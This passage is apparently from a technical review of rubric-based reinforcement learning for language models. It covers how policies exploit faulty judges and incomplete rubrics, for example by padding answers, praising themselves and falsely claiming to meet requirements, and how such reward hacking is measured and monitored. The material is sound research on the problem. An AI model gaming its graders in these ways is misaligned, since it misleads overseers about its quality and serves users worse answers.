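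Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per question with public reward models, which gave agreement the higher average on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. They then drew several responses from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the selected answers more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. This supports the condition, although choosing among finished responses is simpler than training a model.

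### Late and sudden exploitation

In real training, the policy learns only from the rollouts it samples. If none of the eight rollouts for the boiling question says 100 °C, they all score 0.6 and the wrong criterion has no effect on the update. Egashira and colleagues saw this with an instruction-tuned model. The checker would have accepted any answer containing "python", but the model never wrote the word during training, so the error didn't affect what it learned.

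Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured when exploitation begins. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on rubric scores and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Such a bonus works like an extra criterion unrelated to quality. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of those six, the behaviour became at least 40% more common within the next 100 steps. Exploitation never began in the other two runs, and the researchers suspect that the behaviour was too rare for the policy to discover.

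They also calculated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if responses with the feature were more likely than others to score well without the bonus, and below 1 if they were less likely. They used only the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had started. These are the runs on an instruction-following dataset:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|
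| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The three runs on health questions followed the same pattern, with odds ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57 and starting points at steps 68, 91 and 460. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the amplification condition, because a feature that usually comes with poor answers has a lower average reward, which partly cancels the bonus.

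Training is also more likely to reinforce a rare behaviour if the author wrongly rewards it in many rubrics than if the error appears in only one. Suppose the policy shows the behaviour in one response out of a thousand. If a single rubric rewards it, a run that samples 80 responses per prompt has only about an 8% chance of producing an example for that prompt. If a tenth of the rubrics for 12,519 medical prompts reward it, one pass with 16 rollouts per prompt will include about 20 rewarded examples. Each makes the behaviour a little more likely, possibly on other prompts too, so the next pass will include more.

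### Why errors among the best responses matter most

The factor *e*^(*λr*) also determines which grading errors do the most harm. With *λ* = 10, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 before training, 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the original top tenth by score and less than 0.01% from the bottom tenth. Errors in grading poor responses hardly matter because the policy soon stops producing them.

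*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem. It assumes that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that grading errors only change the order of the responses. It compares a reward that ranks the worst responses backwards with one that ranks the best backwards. When half of all responses are ranked backwards, the formula gives the following average quality after training, compared with 0.5 before training.

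| Grading | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 4 | *λ* = 10 | *λ* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Best half in reverse order | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Both kinds of error do little harm at first. As optimisation gets stronger, errors in grading the worst responses stop mattering, but errors in grading the best ones eventually undo nearly all the progress.

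This rise and fall is called reward overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described it in 2023 for reward models, in experiments that used a stronger model in place of true human preferences. As training went on, the gap between the learned reward and the stronger model's scores kept growing.

The result suggests that a missing rubric criterion may do more harm late in training. While the policy still omits the cause or the cooking time, the boiling rubric gives it useful feedback. Once all rollouts meet the four criteria, they all score 1.0, and the rubric can't distinguish a sound answer from one that adds the false claim about salt.

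Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea by having GPT-4.1 revise rubrics after reading pairs of sample answers. Policies trained on rubrics revised with one pair from a stronger model beat a fixed opponent on 26.5% of health prompts and 42.2% of finance prompts, compared with 22.4% and 39.1% when the pair came from a weaker model. The differences fit the theory, though the stronger model's answers may also have contained more facts to turn into criteria. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, these results can't show whether its own mistakes persisted.

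The theorem also assumes that responses of equal quality get equal scores, so it doesn't cover errors that depend on a particular feature, such as the wrong temperature. Such errors can spread from a rare response, as the boiling example shows.

### Systematic errors that did little harm

Some systematic errors are hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a set of programming problems in which some tests accept incorrect programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. The share of wrongly accepted programs also didn't grow over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They caution that 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in their survey used a Qwen model, and that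 most of the tasks were mathematical.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, seem to have found that systematic errors are less harmful than random ones. They trained reward models on people's comparisons of two answers, labelled on a seven-point scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They corrupted some labels, either by moving them one level, which they called "systematic shift noise", or by replacing them with random ones. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Accuracy without corruption was 0.843.

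| Share of labels corrupted | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

However, each moved label was equally likely to go up or down, regardless of the content of the answers. Despite its name, this is mostly random noise, and it is much milder than replacing the label, which reverses a preference three times in seven. Moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it can't make the worse answer the preferred one.

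The researchers credit their method, which learns the boundaries between the seven levels and can therefore adjust to annotators who use the scale differently. They may be right, but an error whose direction changes at random doesn't test that explanation. Moving every label up one level would be a fairer test. But that error would be constant, like a rubric that subtracts 0.4 from every response's score, so the test would reveal little about errors that depend on what the response contains. The study also trained only reward models, so there was no policy that could learn to produce responses that triggered the errors.

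## What happened to models trained on faulty judges and incomplete rubrics?

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a program that checks sums. In ordinary rubric training, nobody plants the errors or knows where they are, so Mahmoud and colleagues needed a way to tell a judge's mistakes from a rubric's. They used GRPO to train four copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each combination of prompts (medical or science) and judge (weak or strong). The training was otherwise identical.

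The researchers chose the judges by comparing several candidates' marks on the untrained model's responses with the majority verdict of a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were generous. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts credited a criterion that the panel considered unmet, while 4.4% denied credit for one that the panel considered met.

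The panel had no influence on the rewards, and it graded with the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge.

### Training with a weak judge

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit on 300 test prompts. They then calculated what share of those credits, by weight, all three panel judges rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

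Suppose the judge newly credits a response to the boiling question with the cause (3 points) and the cooking time (2 points), but no one on the panel finds any mention of cooking time. The exploitation rate is then 2/5, or 40%. The measure is cautious because a credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it.

| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
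| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | stayed between 19% and 28% |

A rise in the share of new credits that are wrong doesn't by itself prove that the policy learned to trigger the judge's errors. That share also rises as real improvements become rarer, even if the judge errs as often as before.

The scores are better evidence that the weak judge's errors were not independent noise. Its average score was highest at or near the end of training in both fields, while the panel's peaked midway. In medicine, the panel's average rose from 0.246 to 0.379 and then slipped to 0.360. If the weak judge's errors had been independent, its average would have risen and fallen with the true quality of the responses.

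Scores on HealthBench showed a similar decline.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The model trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200, even though its training score kept rising steadily.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model. Both reached higher panel scores than the 7-billion version, but their exploitation rates followed the same pattern, starting near 39% and climbing by about 25 points.

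### The errors that judges repeat

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly awarded credits from the four runs. One language model described why each had been awarded, and another sorted the descriptions into types.

| Type of error | Share | What it would look like on the boiling question |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | "States the temperature and explains the cause" credited for the temperature alone |
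| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | Credit for lower air pressure when the response mentions only altitude |
| A related claim counts as the required one | 29.4% | Credit for a longer cooking time when the response says that cooking is "different" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. These proportions also hardly changed during training or between medicine and science, so training seems to have produced more of the errors the judges already made, not new kinds.

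Judge errors can also be systematic, which qualifies the contrast between author error and judge noise. A judge that tends to accept answers meeting only half of a two-part criterion will do so on every rubric that contains one, so this error can affect more prompts than a wrong boiling point, which affects only one. Unlike with a wrong criterion, though, having another judge grade with the same rubric may reveal the error.

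Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They showed the policy the rubric and had it write answers with the criteria in view. Then they compared how probable the same policy found those answers, word by word, with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

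The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to answer as though it had seen the rubric. In all four runs, it correlated with the panel's scores at between 0.91 and 0.97 and stopped improving at about the same time they did. It is therefore a useful signal for when to stop a run that uses a weak judge, but it can't reveal what a rubric leaves out, because its target is answers written to that rubric.

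### A strong judge and an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without them. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it, while the reverse happened on 8.

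The rubric-free judges also rated several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Each of the three judges rated the trained model's answers as more complete but worse overall.

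The strong judge reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 points with the weak judge and about 0.3 with the strong one. But the science model trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the remaining loss comes from what the rubrics leave out. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. The rest fit neither group.

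| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific claim appears | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several named items appear | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A topic comes up | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| The style is suitable | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer appears | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| The content is correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
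| Something does not appear | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without more medical knowledge. The only category that got worse was the one covering things an answer must not do.

Another of their measurements suggests why answers grew so long. On the medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when its instructions included the criteria and 0.25 when they didn't, so it could already satisfy most criteria once it was given them. The policy never sees the rubric during training, so much of what it can learn is to guess what a rubric author might require. When extra material barely lowers the score, a policy that is guessing does well to include more of it.

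A single author's habits can't fully explain the imbalance, since RubricHub merges drafts from several models. In HealthBench's physician-written criteria, 76.1% of the weight also rewards the presence of something. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than the many ways an answer could go wrong.

On the HealthBench prompts, the same trained model's answers lengthened less, from about 2,070 to 3,440 characters. The rubric-free judges were also more evenly divided, preferring the untrained model on 57% of the 718 prompts that had a clear winner under both methods.

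### Reasons for caution about the reversal

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence about the rubrics' structure as correlational. When they followed individual prompts through training, answers that met more criteria checking for the presence of something were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were wrong didn't rise (−0.01), so the longer answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims.

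The judges' instructions based the factual correctness score on the number of errors, with 7 for none, 5 for one or two, and 1 for five or more. An answer three times as long with the same error rate will therefore score lower. A patient may reasonably care about the total number of errors, but the drop of 0.85 isn't evidence that the model knew less medicine.

The instructions for the rubric-free comparison also told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions amount to a general rubric, written by one team, that penalises the fault in question.

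Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) partially checked this result in *Eat Your Precision* by training the same model on the same medical prompts with a different judge. GPT-5.4, following Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, preferred the trained model to the untrained one on only 3.1% of prompts, so the reversal appeared again, and more strongly.

However, other results from Ryu and colleagues show how much the instructions matter. A model they trained with a modified reward beat the untrained model on 20.7% of prompts under the original instructions and on 88.6% under instructions from another paper. They didn't report results under the second set of instructions for the model trained in the usual way, so it is unclear how much of the reversal would remain if the wording changed.

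The panel is another weak point. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. In medicine, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong training judge 80.2, and the weak one 76.3. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of the strong judge's new credits, but some of those rejections may be mistakes, since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did.

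The researchers also ran each setup only once, so their confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. However, the strong contrast between the judges appeared in both medicine and science.

### Missing criteria or the way scores add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a different explanation for the reversal. On this view, a rubric can list the right criteria and still reward a bad answer, because points for easy criteria in a weighted sum can make up for missing the one that matters. For example, a response that fails to send a patient to hospital can recover the marks with advice about rest and fluids.

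The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical prompts, three times with different random seeds. They measured coverage as the score on HealthBench's criteria for each individual question. They measured appropriateness as the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that practising physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. They used neither set in training.

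Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early; in a repeat of the runs, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physicians' criteria. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

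The size of the fall depended on the judge: 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 8.2 with a judge from the same family as the one that supplied the training rewards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a reasonable choice for the main result because it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65), although no physician graded the trained models' answers.

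To test their explanation, the researchers kept the criteria and changed how they were combined. Their method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort a checklist into two to five groups before training. The model rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause, which names something that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the group earns its full weight only if the response satisfies all of it:

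$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here *W_k* is the total weight of the criteria in group *k*, and *s_i* is 1 if the response satisfies criterion *i* and 0 otherwise. One checklist, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, had 32 criteria. ProRubric turned them into four groups, covering recognition of an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication.

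ProRubric changes the wording as well as the arithmetic, so the researchers also tested simpler versions. These are the results for the small model, averaged over three seeds.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
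| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. This is the clearest evidence for the researchers' diagnosis, because both rubrics contained the same criteria. Shorter answers didn't help, nor did tripling the weight of the critical criteria.

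The last two rows support Mahmoud and colleagues' diagnosis. Adding one criterion recovered 8.2 points without changing the arithmetic. It required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The two remedies together recovered 17.1 points, close to the sum of their separate effects.

The researchers discount the added criterion because it resembles the physicians' criteria used in the test. That objection is fair if the aim is to show a general remedy. But the result still bears on what went wrong, since it is what one would expect if the original rubrics had left out something physicians care about. ProRubric's failure clauses also add conditions that the checklist didn't contain. A judge giving one overall rating may apply its own standards, so that variant doesn't isolate the effect of the arithmetic either.

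A test on answers from the untrained model separates the two causes more clearly. The researchers edited 300 of these answers and measured how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
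| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping alone removed the reward for naming things, so that part of the problem comes from summing the scores. Grouping did little about the edit that added a needless test, because no criterion ruled one out. Only the failure clauses penalized that edit. Deleting the key advice changed none of the three rewards much, which is a serious fault in a medical rubric.

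Ryu and colleagues found less benefit from extra criteria. Adding two general criteria, which required every part of a response to be necessary and correct, raised the trained model's win rate over the untrained one only from 3.1% to 4.3%. Giving more weight to criteria that forbid things raised it to 8.5%.

The weight given to the added criteria may explain some of the difference between the studies. In the ProRubric experiment, the added criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, whereas two criteria of ordinary weight in a typical RubricHub medical rubric would carry about 7%. Ryu and colleagues got a much larger improvement, to 68.0%, by also rewarding the share of a response's sentences that were necessary and correct, so that each unneeded sentence lowered the reward.

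These results suggest that missing criteria and the weighted sum each caused a substantial part of the damage in medicine. Even with both remedies, the model ended 11 points below where it started on appropriateness.

The pattern also varies by subject. With four general criteria, ordinary rubric training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, word-for-word grouping recovered at most about 3 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

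Two strong judges working without a rubric reached opposite conclusions about the science model's training. GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained version in 90.3% of the pairs it decided, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave more credit for completeness, preferred it in only 1.2%.

### What grouping does to a wrong criterion

Grouping helps when the criteria are right, but the same arithmetic increases the effect of a wrong criterion. Suppose the boiling rubric has one group for the temperature and the cause (7 points) and another for the cooking time and the unit (3 points).

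| Response | Sound rubric, added | Sound rubric, grouped | "States 100 °C", added | "States 100 °C", grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 °C, cause, cooking time, unit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 90 °C, cause, unit | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| "About 90." | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 °C, cause, cooking time, unit | 6 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Grouping widens the complete correct answer's lead over the wrong one from 4 points to 7 with the sound rubric, but with the flawed criterion it widens the wrong answer's lead by the same amount. The short correct answer scores zero under either grouped rubric.

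The ProRubric experiments didn't include deliberately false criteria. The instructions for sorting the checklist tell the model to resolve contradictions between criteria, which might catch some errors. But the automatic check that follows confirms only that each criterion belongs to exactly one group, not that it is factually correct.

### Training against a judge with a known bias

The weak judge in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues had many flaws, so nobody could tell which ones the policy had exploited. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding one known bias at a time, as a bonus on top of the rubric score. Their test system, CHERRL, records the rubric score and the bonus separately, so researchers can see when the total is rising only because of the bonus.

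Exploiting the bias lowered the models' ability at the tasks they had trained on. The table covers the six runs in which the policy exploited the bias. It shows scores on IFBench, a test of following instructions, for models trained on instruction-following, and on HealthBench for models trained on health questions.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
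| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a particular format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for kindly closing phrases | not exploited | 43.2 |

Every biased run finished below the run without a bonus, and four of the six finished below the untrained model. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general chatbot benchmark, often did not reflect the damage. The instruction-following model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gave higher scores to the learned habits.

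Making the bias smaller delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. For the bonus on particular words in health answers, exploitation began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3. For the bonus on format, the start moved only from step 262 to step 316. How easily the model could produce the rewarded behaviour was a more useful predictor of how fast it then spread. When asked directly for each behaviour, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time, and the format also spread more slowly during training.

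These biases were artificial, but judges also have exploitable habits that nobody added. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained on rubric scores increasingly claimed that its responses met the requirements, even when the derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still give such responses high marks. Late in training, a keyword search flagged such claims in 3,082 of 4,096 responses. By then, all eight responses received full marks in 41.2% of the groups, so the policy could learn nothing from the rubric in those groups.

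A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses only roughly predicts how well it will work in training. Gupta and Joshi cite one case in which a far more accurate checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points, and another in which a checklist judge produced better models than more accurate specialised reward models did. One likely reason is that the fixed set is written before training, so it may contain few of the responses that a policy finds once it starts to exploit the judge.

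Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could spot exploitation from the training logs. The agent saw prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its best version compared early and late responses and detected exploitation in all six runs. Its estimates of when exploitation began fell outside the expected range by only 11 steps in total. Simpler monitors that examined individual steps missed three of the six runs. All the planted biases left visible traces, such as a repeated phrase or a closing compliment. A model that gradually adds more plausible but unnecessary medical advice would be harder to catch this way.

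## What changes when several authors write the rubric?

Adding judges or rollouts doesn't correct a rubric author's mistake, because every score still comes from the same rubric. A second author may make different mistakes. If one rubric for the boiling question gives credit for 100 °C and three others give credit for about 90 °C, a developer who uses all four can still rank the right answer above the wrong one. How much the extra authors help depends on how often they make the same mistakes and on how the developer combines their rubrics.

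### How much error extra authors remove

Suppose *A* authors each write a rubric for the same prompt, and the developer averages the *A* scores. Each author's rubric error has variance Var(*b*), and the errors of any two authors have correlation *r* across responses. The variance of the averaged error is then

$$\text{Var}(b)\left(r + \frac{1-r}{A}\right)$$

This is the formula for judges who share errors, applied to authors. Adding authors shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. If one author's rubric error has a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the earlier example, the average has these standard deviations:

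| Authors | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.092 |
| 16 | 0.025 | 0.073 | 0.090 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.071 | 0.089 |

Using four rubric authors instead of one halves the error if the authors' errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four authors cut the error by about a fifth, which is already most of the reduction that any number of authors could achieve.

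*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a study of groups of automatic judges, turns the same formula into an effective group size, *A*/(1 + (*A* − 1)*r*). Four authors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more authors at that correlation cannot raise the number above two. In one of the paper's tests, a panel of four judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

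A developer who already grades each response four times to reduce judge noise could use a rubric by a different author each time, and would only need three more rubrics. With a judge noise of 0.20, the total error is 0.141 when all four gradings use the same rubric. With four rubrics, it falls to 0.127 if the authors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.112 if they are independent.

Using several rubrics helps more when the judge grades more consistently. Gerek and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.020 between regradings and 0.081 between rubrics that one model had drafted for the same task. At those values, grading four times with one rubric leaves an error of about 0.082, and grading once with each of four drafts leaves about 0.042. But averaging drafts from one model doesn't remove the errors that the model makes in every draft. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues,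 rubrics from one model are consistent with each other, while rubrics from different models diverge, which is a reason to expect a lower *r* between models than between drafts.

The formula also assumes that the authors are equally good. Suppose two independent authors have errors with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.20. The plain average of their scores has an error standard deviation of 0.112, which is worse than using the first author alone. Giving the better author four times the weight lowers it to 0.089, but the developer has to know which author is better.

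Rubric quality varies by author. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) kept the judge and the coding model fixed, changed only the model that wrote the rubrics, and used the rubrics to pick the best of 16 attempts at each coding task. The success rate was about 45% with rubrics from two open coding models and about 43% with rubrics from Qwen3-32B. Stronger commercial models wrote better rubrics, and some wrote many more criteria per task.

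A test with judges shows how a weak member can make a group less accurate. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three models from different companies grade chatbot conversations and took a majority vote. The panel matched the reference labels 57.1% of the time. Its best member alone matched them 60.4% of the time, and the other two 51.0% and 19.4%. They ran each setup once, so the three-point gap between the panel and its best member may be partly chance.

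### Three rubrics for the boiling question

Suppose three authors each write a rubric worth 10 points. The first thinks water boils at 100 °C everywhere. The second writes a sound rubric. The third forgets the cooking time but adds a check for false claims.

| Criterion | Author 1 | Author 2 | Author 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 100 °C | 4 | | |
| Gives the boiling point as about 90 °C | | 4 | 4 |
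| Names lower air pressure as the cause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Notes that food takes longer to cook | 2 | 2 | |
| States the unit of temperature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes no false claims | | | 2 |

The next table shows scores out of 10 for three responses. All three give the cause, the cooking time and the unit. One is correct, one adds the false claim that a spoonful of salt brings the boiling point back up to 100 °C, and one gives the temperature as 100 °C.

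| Rubric | Correct | Correct, with the salt claim | Says 100 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 alone | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Author 2 alone | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Author 3 alone | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Average of the three scores | 8.7 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| All criteria pooled, duplicates removed | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Criteria that at least two authors wrote | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Criteria that all three wrote | 10 | 10 | 10 |

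Averaging ranks the responses correctly. The first author's mistake and the third author's insight each have only a third of their effect, so a response loses 0.7 points for the salt claim, whereas the third author alone would have deducted 2.

Pooling restores the cooking time that the third author forgot and the check that the other two lacked. But it also adds "States 100 °C", and once the developer removes duplicates, the two temperature criteria carry equal weight. A response earns the same credit for giving either temperature, so the temperature no longer affects the ranking. Only the third author's check keeps the wrong answer below the correct one, and the wrong answer ties with the response that gives the right temperature but adds a false remark about salt.

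Removing the duplicate discarded the information that two of the three authors had asked for 90 °C. If the developer keeps the duplicates, the pooled rubric has 30 points and gives the same result as averaging (26/30, or 8.7 out of 10, for the correct response). When the rubrics have different totals, the pooled score is a weighted average, in which an author whose rubric has twice as many points gets twice the weight.

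Requiring two authors per criterion happens to recover the sound rubric here. It drops the wrong temperature and, with it, the check for false claims. Requiring all three authors leaves only the cause and the unit, because one mistaken author is enough to remove the temperature, which is what the question asked for. All three responses then get full marks.

Averaging handles the wrong temperature easily because the other authors wrote a criterion that opposes it. Usually no other criterion opposes an unnecessary one, such as a single author's demand for a practical consequence that the user never asked for. Averaging three rubrics cuts that criterion's weight from 2 points in 10 to 2 in 30, but still rewards the same behaviour. When the rollouts are otherwise equal, GRPO can undo that reduction because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

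### What agreement rules throw away

Suppose that three authors work independently, and that each has a 50% chance of writing any particular good criterion and a 10% chance of writing any particular bad one. The 50% figure is close to the share of human criteria that the best method in RubricBench recovered.

| Rule | Chance that a good criterion survives | Chance that a bad one survives |
|---|---|---|
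| One author | 50% | 10% |
| Pool three authors | 87.5% | 27.1% |
| Keep if at least two wrote it | 50% | 2.8% |
| Keep if all three wrote it | 12.5% | 0.1% |

The majority rule keeps as many good criteria as a single author would write and removes almost three quarters of the bad ones. Unanimity removes nearly every bad criterion but also most of the good ones, and with five authors only 3% of the good ones would remain. Averaging leaves the proportion of good to bad criteria the same on average, since each author contributes both at the usual rate, but the proportion varies less from one prompt to the next.

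The second column assumes that the authors make errors independently. If all three share the habit behind a bad criterion, either all of them write it or none do, so it has a 10% chance of surviving under every rule in the table. Requiring agreement therefore removes errors particular to one author but keeps errors they share. None of these rules can add a criterion that no author wrote.

A developer can avoid some of the loss by asking people to vote on criteria they didn't write. *RubricBench* kept only criteria that two annotators had written independently. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts vote on whether to keep each criterion on an existing list, and it needs at least two votes to stay. This rule should lose fewer insights, because an expert may recognise a good criterion without having thought of it.

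*ConRub-Med* (2026) provides some direct evidence that agreement selects better criteria. Two experts compared 136 criteria that survived a consensus process with 136 from a single model, without knowing which were which. The criteria were for 17 questions from the medical set of Gunjal and colleagues. Both experts rated the consensus criteria higher for clinical relevance, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. The researchers had matched the two groups for size and for how well they covered a reference, so the comparison provides no evidence about what the consensus process discarded.

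The cost of unanimity also grows with the number of verdicts that have to match. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, analysed a financial benchmark that kept a criterion only if three judges gave the same verdict as each other on the answers of all ten AI systems. If each of *K* judges errs with probability *ε* on each of *M* answers, independently of the others, the chance that a criterion survives is

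$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)^K + \varepsilon^K\right]^M$$

The benchmark kept 25.5% of its criteria, which corresponds to a judge error rate of about 4.5%. Judges who are right more than 95% of the time can therefore cause a benchmark to lose three quarters of its criteria, and the formula does not take the quality of the criteria into account. At the same error rate, 6.5% of criteria would be kept with 20 systems and 0.4% with 40.

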